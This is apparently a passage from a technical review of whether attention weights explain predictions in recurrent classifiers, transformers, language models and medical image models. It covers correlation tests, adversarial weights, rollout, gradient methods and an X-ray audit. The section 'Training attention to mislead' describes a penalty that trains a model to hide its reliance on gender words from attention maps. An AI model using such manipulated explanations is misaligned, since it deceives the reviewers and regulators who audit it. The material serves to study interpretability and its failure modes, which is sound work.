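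The objection is much weaker for the BiLSTM, where the other methods agreed with one another at 0.43 on average but with attention at only 0.18. The gap was largest on IMDb, where unrelated methods agreed with one another at 0.56 to 0.74 and with attention at 0.20 to 0.25. It disappeared on SNLI, where the corresponding ranges were 0.16 to 0.27 and 0.22 to 0.32. Neely and colleagues therefore have a good case for transformers and for some sentence-pair tasks. But most of the dispute concerned recurrent classifiers of single texts, and there attention does agree with the other methods less than they agree with one another.

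A later version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), adds an example in which several methods highlight roughly the same words of a film review, yet the average τ between their rankings is 0.01. τ can therefore be low even when methods agree on the few words a reader of the heatmap would notice. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree well with other measures on the top few words, that gradients aren't the ground truth, and that how strong a correlation ought to be is subjective.

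### Changing the weights

To test their second expectation, Jain and Wallace checked whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction for a text. They kept the word vectors, replaced the weights and reran only the final layer. In one version they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. In the other they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

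Jain and Wallace open with a negative film review that a BiLSTM scored 0.01, where 1 is positive. The original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the output at 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting the attended words is misleading.

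Some simple arithmetic shows why such weights are easy to find. In a classifier with two classes, the final layer computes a single score. Let cⱼ, the contribution of word j, be the score the text would get if all the attention went to that word's vector. The actual score is then the weighted average:

s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

If three words have contributions (3, 1, 2), weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) give 0.3 + 0.1 + 1.6 = 2.0. Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) also give 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.0, even though the third word has gone from 80% of the attention to none.

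Jain and Wallace measured the distance between two sets of weights, p and q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the two sets to get m and then applies the KL divergence twice:

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here m is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the two KL terms are 0.335 and 0.511, and the divergence is 0.42. The divergence reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when the two sets of weights have no words in common. Jain and Wallace's search got close to that maximum for many texts in all of their datasets.

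The search succeeds because many different sets of weights give the same score. When three weights must add up to one, only two are free to vary, and fixing the score leaves one. In the example, any weights of the form (a, a, 1 − 2a), with a between 0 and 0.5, give a score of 2. The average IMDB review has 179 words, so 177 weights are still free to vary after the score is fixed. When the classifier is confident, the weights can vary even more, because the function that turns scores into probabilities is nearly flat at the extremes. Scores of 5 and 6 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998, a difference within the search's tolerance of 0.01.

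Different weights can't produce the same score when that score is as high or as low as the words allow. In the example, a score of 3 requires weights of (1, 0, 0). Something like this probably explains Jain and Wallace's main exception, records that the model classified as showing diabetes. For these records, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only fairly similar alternatives. Jain and Wallace conjecture that these predictions depend on a few words that indicate diabetes, so the score drops when attention moves away from them.

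Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject this test, mainly because the alternative weights don't come from any model. During training, the attention layer and the rest of the network adapt to each other. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the layer that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text, but never showed that a single trained network could produce all those weights. They had themselves noted that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternatives.

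Grimsley (2020) goes further and argues from the philosophy of science that attention layers over text can't provide causal explanations. According to the summary in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), a causal explanation requires being able to intervene on the attention while everything else stays the same, and deep networks don't allow this. That seems too strong for these classifiers, because Jain and Wallace held the word vectors fixed while they changed the weights. The changed weights were no longer the output of the unchanged attention layer, but any intervention on a mechanism has to override something.

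Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the alternative weights aren't competing explanations of what the trained model did, because the model never used them. The test is still informative about the final layer. If the weight on "waste" can move elsewhere without changing the prediction, the prediction didn't depend on the weight being there. It may still have depended on the word "waste", since the recurrent connections could have copied the relevant information into the vector for "was".

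### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided that ambiguity by testing only whether attention weights show which vectors matter to the layers after attention, ignoring the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the model's top class changed. The rescaling keeps the weighted sum of the vectors from shrinking towards zero, as it never does in training.

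Serrano and Smith's classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the rating that went with a review. Half used a hierarchical design, with one attention layer for the words in each sentence and another for the sentences. The other half had a single attention layer for all the words of the text. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer of each model. Removing the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But in the hierarchical models with recurrent networks, neither removal changed the decision for 84 to 90% of the texts. For only about 8 to 12%, removing the highest weight changed the decision and removing a random one didn't.

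The three-word example shows how a word with a large attention weight can have little effect on the score. Removing the third word's weight of 0.8 and rescaling the other two gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the score stays at exactly 2.0 because the third word's contribution equals the average of the other two. Removing the first word's weight of 0.1 instead lowers the score to 1.89.

Serrano and Smith mention a more charitable explanation, which is redundancy. Several sentences of a question may each be enough to identify the topic as sports, so the model can lose any one of them without changing its decision. To allow for this, they removed weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. They compared the ranking by attention with a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and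 a ranking by the product of that gradient and the weight.

Changing a model's decision often took fewer removals with the attention ranking than with the random ranking, but frequently took more than with the gradient ranking. In ten of the 16 models that mix words before attention, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Redundancy in the texts can't explain this difference, since both rankings were tested on the same texts.

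The results also fit the mixing explanation. In models that attended directly to all the words of a text, a very large share of the weights could often be removed without changing the decision if the words had first gone through a recurrent network. Decisions changed after far fewer removals when each vector drew on only a few neighbouring words, and after fewer still when there was no mixing. Without mixing, ranking the weights by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, though ranking them by the product of the two often worked better than either.

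Pruthi and colleagues object that Serrano and Smith, like Jain and Wallace, altered a model after training. The objection has less force against Serrano and Smith, who use removal only to rank the vectors the model really had and don't present the altered weights as alternative explanations. A fairer limitation, which they state themselves, is that they tested only classification and counted a vector as important only if it helped decide the top class.

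### Would a trained model produce other weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, each of which involves training a model instead of altering one already trained. They applied the tests to Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets and reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained the BiLSTM with every attention weight fixed at the same value, to find out whether the task needed attention. On AG News, a dataset of news articles, this uniform model had an F1 of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. On 20 Newsgroups the scores were 0.934 and 0.942. The difference was substantial only on Diabetes, where they were 0.706 and 0.775. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from the later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation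 if you don't need it". This weakens Jain and Wallace's most dramatic result, the correlations of 0.08 to 0.13, which came from 20 Newsgroups.

However, the uniform test only measures whether the task requires learned attention. A network trained with uniform weights can adapt to them, so even if it performs well, a network that learned attention may still depend on it.

Text classification may also be a poor task for studying attention. Bibal and colleagues cite Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who argue that when a model classifies a single text, attention merely gates each vector, and that it matters far more in translation and in tasks with two texts. Neely and colleagues' results on SNLI, which has two texts, were mixed. Replacing uniform weights with learned ones raised DistilBERT's accuracy from 0.770 to 0.871, but their BiLSTM's only from 0.804 to 0.807. The BiLSTM attended to each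 sentence without reference to the other, so it may not have been the kind of model Vashishth and colleagues had in mind.

For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same BiLSTM from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. The weights were stable on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. On Diabetes, the weights for negative cases varied a lot between runs, so finding very different weights there is less impressive. This comparison is useful, but variation between runs doesn't make any one attention map unfaithful. Two networks can reach the same prediction in different ways, and each map could correctly describe its own network. The variation matters more to someone who hopes to learn from the map which words indicate diabetes in general.

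The third test shows whether the weights contain useful information about the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours, and made it use weights from elsewhere in both training and testing. The table gives its F1 score with four kinds of weights. The adversarial weights come from the fourth test, in which they trained a model to attend differently.

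| Weights used as a guide | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple classifier performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On IMDb, its F1 was 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. There was no such gap on Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset's many positive cases and a few telltale words, which make good weights hard to replace. The adversarial weights also differed less from the originals on Anemia than on the other datasets.

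This is good evidence that trained attention isn't arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because it shows that the highlighted words are useful to a second model, but the first model may have relied on something else. The weights could also convey more than the importance of single words. The network that computed them had processed the whole text, so their pattern may carry information about all of it, just as a choice of snippets can.

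The fourth test answers the complaint about weights that no model produces. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM to imitate the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. For each text, the training minimised

loss = (difference between predictions) − λ × KL(new weights‖old weights)

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. On IMDb, one such model reached an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905 (the original had 0.902). On Diabetes, a divergence of 0.409 cost nothing, but at 0.646 the F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690.

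Jain and Wallace were right that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions, as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also show that the original search made this look easier than it is. For the same change in attention, the trained models' predictions changed more than those in Jain and Wallace's search. In one IMDb example, the trained model still spread its attention over several words, while the search had put all of it on one.

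The IMDb adversary deserved more discussion in the dispute. It predicted as well as the original model, yet its attention weights guided the simple classifier worse than uniform weights did (0.700 against 0.863). The information it needed must have reached the final layer through vectors at positions other than those of the informative words. An ordinary BiLSTM's weights tend to fall on useful words, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

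### Training attention to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how someone could exploit this. They chose words that a model is not supposed to use, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training for attending to them:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

Here A is the total attention on the forbidden words. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if half the attention goes to those words, 4.6 if 99% does, and almost zero if hardly any does. The penalty does not discourage the model from using the words without attending to them.

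One task was to use short biographies to tell surgeons from other physicians. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender became a useful clue. An ordinary BiLSTM was 96.4% accurate and put 50.3% of its attention on words that reveal gender. When training penalised attention to those words, accuracy was still 96.4%, but the attention on them fell to 0.08%. A BiLSTM without access to the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was almost certainly still using them.

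In a second task, which makes the case more clearly, Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. A BiLSTM classified 63.3% correctly without the pronouns and 100% with them. Its accuracy stayed at 100% after the penalty had removed practically all attention from the pronouns. When they then set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero, the model still classified over 99% correctly, so the recurrent connections had already passed the information to neighbouring positions. A model without recurrent connections fell to about 50% in the same test. During training, it had instead lengthened the pronouns' vectors so that even a tiny weight on them had an effect.

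The trick reduced accuracy in one case, where the forbidden words were an entire film review, followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia. The penalised BiLSTM's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed above 90%.

To test whether the maps would deceive people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students predictions from the surgeon task with the attended words highlighted. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw manipulated attention. They rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions at 3.00 out of 4 for ordinary attention and 2.67 for manipulated attention. Weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method also hid the role of gender, but they often concentrated on one uninformative word and scored only 1.00. Three participants is a very small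 sample, and the 66% doesn't measure the students' accuracy because nobody knows how many predictions gender influenced. But even a larger group probably couldn't have detected gender's influence from a map that highlighted no gender words.

Pruthi and colleagues worry that companies might mislead regulators in this way. The result is just as much a problem for well-meaning developers who want human-like attention. Training that rewards attention to the words people mark influences attention in a similar way, so it could produce the outcome Dembinsky and colleagues warn of, a convincing attention map for a model that still relies on the old cues.

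### The case for using saliency methods instead

Bastings and Filippova question why anyone should want to use attention as an explanation. They observe that the goal of most papers in the dispute is to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the person who wants to know is usually a developer, who cares about faithfulness. Other methods, which they call saliency methods, exist for exactly that purpose. These include gradients, occlusion, and methods that distribute the output score backwards through the network, as in the horse classifier's heatmap. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero even for a word that mattered.

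Bastings and Filippova also distinguish sensitivity from saliency. Suppose a model computes the score 5x₁ + x₂ and the input is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 4. The gradients, which measure sensitivity, are 5 and 1, so they highlight x₁ even though it contributes nothing to this score. Multiplying each gradient by its input measures saliency and gives 0 and 4, which correctly attributes the whole score to x₂.

Their main argument is that saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from the words to the output, while attention weights describe a single step in the middle, after the words have already mixed. They also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could just use the gradients. Convenience is a poor excuse, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass backwards through the network. (Occlusion is more expensive: a review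 of 179 words takes 180 runs.)

Bastings and Filippova's case for saliency methods over attention is strong for recurrent classifiers of single texts, where the saliency methods agree reasonably well. It is weaker where the methods disagree, because a developer then has to choose one without knowing which is right. Bastings and Filippova don't recommend a particular method. They acknowledge that some are unreliable, that blanking out words creates inputs unlike the training data, and that a list of scores for single words can't fully explain a deep network.

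Bibal and colleagues defend attention by arguing that models already learn attention weights to improve performance, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations. They add that the dispute has prompted researchers to try to make attention more faithful. For example, Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep the vectors at different positions distinct, and Tutek and Šnajder (2020) trained each vector to stay closer to its own word. Both report more faithful attention. However, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that making attention sparse, so that only a few words get any weight, lowered its agreement with importance measures.

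Bastings and Filippova accept that attention could still be a good explanation for a different user with a different goal, and they mention a study in which attention trained on human rationales helped people finish a task faster. But developers who accept their argument and want a model to rely on the evidence people would use should compare people's rationales with the saliency map before they consider the attention weights.

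### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Much of the disagreement between the two 2019 papers is about whether attention weights can explain a prediction when other weights give the same output. Jain and Wallace treat the existence of such alternatives as evidence against the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that one explanation doesn't become false because another exists.

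Whether attention explains a prediction depends partly on what people want from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers define it as a plausible account, which need not be faithful. By that definition, the alternative weights don't count against attention, and the right test is to ask people whether the account is plausible. A stricter definition requires an explanation to show how a model gets from input to output. For that definition, Wiegreffe and Pinter consider Jain and Wallace's demand for uniqueness well defined and their approach valuable. Anyone who wants to use attention to check a model needs an explanation that meets the stricter definition.

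Even on the stricter notion, the demand for uniqueness treats several different situations as the same. In the review where either "superb" or "excellent" is enough, one map could highlight the first word and another the second, and both would identify sufficient evidence. Jain and Wallace consider this possibility and say that the model should then highlight both words. It is reasonable to ask for that completeness, but a map that highlights only one of the two sufficient words is incomplete rather than false.

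Neely and colleagues argue that ranking words by importance captures only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings could be equally faithful. For example, when two words together make one sentence contradict another, it isn't clear that either should rank first.

In the "waste" and "was" example, the BiLSTM used only one set of weights to score the review. The existence of another set that gives the same score doesn't show that the heatmap misreports the weights. It does count against the further claim that the review got a low score because the weight was on "waste", and this objection holds even if explanations don't have to be unique. But it isn't conclusive on its own, because if two words were each enough to produce the low score, shifting weight away from one of them would also leave the score unchanged.

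Evidence has largely settled most of the other disagreements for these networks. In recurrent classifiers of single texts, attention is a noisy guide to which words matter, and gradients are usually a better one. Trained weights are not arbitrary, since they help a simpler model. But a network can learn quite different weights with little or no loss of accuracy on some datasets, and a developer can deliberately make the weights hide what the network uses.

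Wiegreffe (2019) lists three conditions that attention should meet if it is a faithful explanation: good performance should require it, trained models with similar predictions should not differ much in their attention, and the weights should work well in a model without context. The BiLSTM on Diabetes meets these conditions fairly well, since uniform weights lower its performance, extreme changes in attention reduce its accuracy, and its weights work well in the model without context. The BiLSTM on IMDb does worse, because a model with almost completely different attention predicted just as well. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a summary of the reply to Jain and Wallace, therefore recommends running the tests for each task and drawing separate conclusions.

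## Testing attention in transformers, language models and medical imaging

Most of the recurrent classifiers in the 2019 dispute produced one set of attention weights for each text. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,024 sets for every token it produces (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The two obvious ways to reduce these to a single map, showing only the last layer or averaging all the sets, often give misleading results.

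### Why a large weight can mean little

Every layer of a transformer mixes information between positions, which was already a problem in recurrent classifiers. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They measured each word's importance by replacing the word with a placeholder and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between importance and attention was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

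The length of the value vectors matters too, because attention multiplies each vector by its weight. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. A heatmap of the weights would show the first token as four times as important, although it contributes a fifth as much. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, an early language model, tokens that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors.

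Many heads also put most of their weight on attention sinks, tokens that carry no information about the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the first token, which marks the beginning of the sequence. In Llama and most other large language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) points out that the marker therefore holds no information about the prompt. A raw attention map of such a model mostly highlights a token that cannot contain any evidence.

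Attention sinks exist because the weights have to add up to one even when a head has nothing useful to contribute. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. In their example, the first token's value vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that this happens because the output can't be longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths. With 95% of the weight on a vector of length 0.1 and 5% on vectors of length 2, the output's length is at most 0.195. The transformer adds this output to the vector already at that position, so that vector barely changes.

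Limiting the mixing in this way seems useful. When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from Gemma 7B, replacing a single word, such as "greatest" with "best", changed the vectors at other positions much more than it did with the marker present.

### Weighting attention by the value vectors

The simplest repair is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues did this for BERT in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), using 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives large attention weights to full stops, commas and the separators between passages. These tokens contributed little when measured by weight times length. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so large weights on separators tended to go with short vectors.

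Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention maps for their original purpose, matching words between two languages. From a transformer that translates German into English, they extracted more accurate word pairs when they took the vectors' lengths into account.

However, a vector's length does not reflect its direction, so two tokens that contribute 3 and −3 to the same entry both look important even though they cancel out. The correction also covers only one layer, so it does not remove the effect of mixing in earlier layers.

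### Rollout

Abnar and Zuidema addressed the mixing with a method called attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. It has three steps:

1. Average the heads in each layer, which gives one matrix W per layer. Row i holds the weights position i puts on every position.
2. Average W with the identity matrix I, so A = 0.5W + 0.5I. This allows for the residual connection, through which each position keeps its old vector and adds the attention output to it.
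3. Multiply the matrices, with the last layer on the left.

Take two tokens and two layers:

| Layer | Weights W | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [[0.2, 0.8], [0.5, 0.5]] | [[0.6, 0.4], [0.25, 0.75]] |
| 2 | [[0.9, 0.1], [0.4, 0.6]] | [[0.95, 0.05], [0.2, 0.8]] |

Token 2 can reach the final vector of token 1 by two routes. It can enter token 1 in layer 1 and stay there, or stay in its own position and enter token 1 in layer 2:

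0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.38 + 0.0375 ≈ 0.42

The last layer's raw attention weight on token 2 is only 0.10, but token 2's share over both layers is 0.42 because layer 1 had already mixed much of token 2 into token 1.

Attention flow, the method that made BERT's maps agree much better with readers' gaze, treats the same numbers as pipe capacities. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so token 1 gets 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 and token 2 gets 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. These values no longer add up to one.

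In the verb experiment, the last layer's correlation with importance rose from 0.29 for raw attention to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This is a large improvement, but the network was small and one word usually determines the answer in this task. Abnar and Zuidema also compared the maps with gradients for a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews, and found correlations of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

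Rollout ignores the value vectors and assumes that attention supplies half of every new vector, even when a head puts nearly all its weight on a sink and adds almost nothing. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal vectors change. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in models where positions attend only backwards, both methods will favour the earliest tokens unless researchers correct for the number of positions each token can attend to.

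### Maps for a particular answer

Rollout produces the same map for every possible answer. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reproduces a comparison on photos with several objects, in which rollout highlights two dogs although the prediction concerns only one of them. A method can find the evidence for one answer only if it uses the path from attention to that answer's score.

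Gradient-weighted attention does this by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, give a common version:

M = average over all layers and heads of A × max(G, 0)

Here A is a matrix of attention weights and G is the matrix of gradients, and they are multiplied entry by entry. Suppose two image patches have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and gradients of −2 and 4. Raw attention favours the first patch. The products are −1.4 and 1.2, and the negative product is set to zero, so the map shows only the second patch as evidence for the answer. The method uses weight times gradient because it estimates how much the score would fall if that weight were set to zero. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with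 the weight, which is seldom true in a deep network.

Relevance propagation starts from the answer's score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, back towards the input. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, uses this method to replace each head's attention weight with a relevance score. The method multiplies the relevance by the gradient, removes negative values and combines the layers much as rollout does. In the photo with two dogs, the resulting map highlights the dog that matches the class.

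### When the highlighted part counts against the answer

Attention weights can't be negative, so an attention map can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". If the model calls the review negative, "good service" is evidence against that decision, but raw attention can only mark both phrases as important.

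Their test hides the part of the input with the largest score and checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction the score implies. If a map highlights a region as supporting the answer but confidence rises when that region is hidden, the map fails for that example. The table gives average results for transformers that answer questions about images. It also includes comprehensiveness, one of the two deletion scores, for comparison (higher is better).

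| Map | Share of failures | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Attention × vector length | 0.423 | 0.146 |
| Rollout | 0.434 | 0.073 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.419 | 0.120 |
| Relevance propagation with gradients | 0.265 | 0.194 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 0.212 | 0.318 |

Raw attention finds influential regions, since its comprehensiveness is well above random. But the region it ranked highest counted against the answer in 45% of cases, almost as often as a region chosen at random. Rollout was hardly better on this test and worse on comprehensiveness, so its success on verbs did not carry over. In simpler networks with one attention layer, raw attention failed 31% of the time, compared with 7% for attention times gradient.

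Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of gradients largely to their sign, but one of their own comparisons suggests that gradients also help by shifting the map towards inputs that matter more. On one set of image questions, raw attention failed in 40% of cases. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 27%, while multiplying it by only the size, which carries no information about direction, reduced it to 25%. Using both reduced it to 6%.

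### Learning how much each head counts

All of these methods combine the heads by a fixed rule. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn from experiments how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, gives a passage the score

score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₙaₙ

where aₕ is the attention head h gives the passage while the model writes its response, and θₕ is a coefficient for that head. Suppose one head divides its attention between two passages as 0.9 and 0.1, and another as 0.2 and 0.8. Simple averaging gives 0.55 and 0.45, which favours the first passage. If the coefficients are 0.1 and 2, the scores are 0.49 and 1.61, which strongly favours the second.

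To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hide about half of the input at random and record how likely the model still is to write the same response. They repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. They then adjust the coefficients so that the total score of the visible parts tracks the response's probability as closely as possible. They only need to learn one set of coefficients per model, which they can then apply to new texts.

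They tested AT2 on summaries and answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the written reasoning of a version of DeepSeek-R1. AT2 consistently identified influential text better than averaging attention or using gradients, and about as well as running many deletions for each new example. Averaging worked especially poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. When that model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, AT2 highlighted words related to the kicks, while the highest average attention went to a seemingly arbitrary token. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

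Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the language model. AT2 can then score a response in less than half the time of one run, while deletion needs at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. After roughly 2,000 responses, AT2 therefore takes less computation overall, even counting the training. On questions that require facts from two passages among many irrelevant ones, keeping only the passages AT2 scored highest improved the model's answers.

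AT2 is the best evidence so far that attention in language models contains usable information about what influenced an answer. The same attention weights were unreliable without AT2's learned coefficients, so this result doesn't support using ordinary attention maps as explanations. AT2's training and evaluation both measure influence by removing passages, so its scores predict the effect of removing a passage. They do not establish that the heads with large coefficients carried the information.

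### Changing attention in language models

A direct way to test whether attention matters is to change it while the model runs. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this with function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation), which they suspected help a model carry information across a sentence. They added up to 2 to the attention score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers.

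Attention to function tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but performance hardly changed. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average over distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse over longer ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though that result comes from only two runs.

Adding new function tokens worked better. When Dangal and Shakya inserted commas near clause boundaries, GPT-2's probability for a target word 80 tokens away fell by 0.007, compared with 0.029 when they inserted random content words. They conclude that function tokens help through the information their vectors hold rather than the attention they receive. However, they inserted the content words at random positions, so the commas' placement may explain some of the difference.

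The null results are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. A bonus of 2 can multiply a small weight by about 7, but the weights rose by only 16 to 24%, which is surprisingly little. The 24% rise was in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where the average weight on a function token went from 0.0112 to 0.0139. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the change only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern tokens 40 to 90 positions back. Raising attention in every head at once might also cancel out a benefit in a few of them.

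They also argue that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their main comparison suggests that it does. Attention faded faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA also retrieved fewer facts (58.5% against 84.0% at a distance of 80 tokens).

Zhu and colleagues changed what an attention sink contains by letting the first token attend to the whole prompt at one layer while the model processes the prompt. The first token then holds a summary that later tokens can use. The method requires no retraining. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised average accuracy on four sets of image questions from 77.3% to 78.6%, and accuracy on the set that requires several steps of reasoning from 65.9% to 68.1%. A rival method that changes how much attention the first token receives lowered the average to 74.8%, although it did almost as well as theirs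 on the older Qwen2.5-VL.

After the change, later layers put less weight on the first token and more on the content of the prompt. Changing what one vector held therefore made the attention map more sensible. Training for human-like attention pushes weight directly onto the right words, which may not have the same effect.

### An audit of medical image models

Medicine is one of the areas where people most want to check a model's evidence, and radiologists' outlines provide a basis for comparison. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) audited vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model, in its original form and in versions they had fine-tuned to answer consistently when a question is reworded. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, built for radiology, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general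 model. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM heatmaps served as controls.

Sadanandan and Behzadan compared attention with boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings on 637 X-rays. They took the attention from the last word of the text to each of 256 image patches, averaged it over the heads of the middle layers and kept the top tenth. The original MedGemma's attention matched the true boxes slightly less well (a score of 0.037) than it matched boxes of the wrong size or in the wrong place (0.042 to 0.052).

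On another 643 cases with exact outlines, no map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total inside the outline. Rollout was the worst of the methods for MedGemma, with its brightest point inside the outline in 0.3% of cases.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used an occlusion test to measure which image patches the models depended on. They covered each patch with grey in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. They then calculated the rank correlation between the resulting occlusion map and the attention map.

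| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion map | Share of occlusion map in radiologists' boxes | Share of attention in the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

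In MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less. Only LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation between attention and importance, but 99.1% of its answers stayed the same when it received only the text. Covering a patch can't change much in a model that hardly uses the image, so its attention had almost nothing to explain. Choosing an attention map by correlation alone would therefore have favored the one model that nearly ignored the X-ray.

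Rollout, gradient-weighted attention and Integrated Gradients did about as badly as raw attention. For the original MedGemma, the correlation with the size of each patch's effect, regardless of direction, was −0.26 for both raw attention and rollout, −0.24 for gradient-weighted attention and −0.28 for Integrated Gradients. Attention sinks may be part of the cause, since they also occur on uninformative image patches. They can't be the whole cause, because Integrated Gradients doesn't use attention weights.
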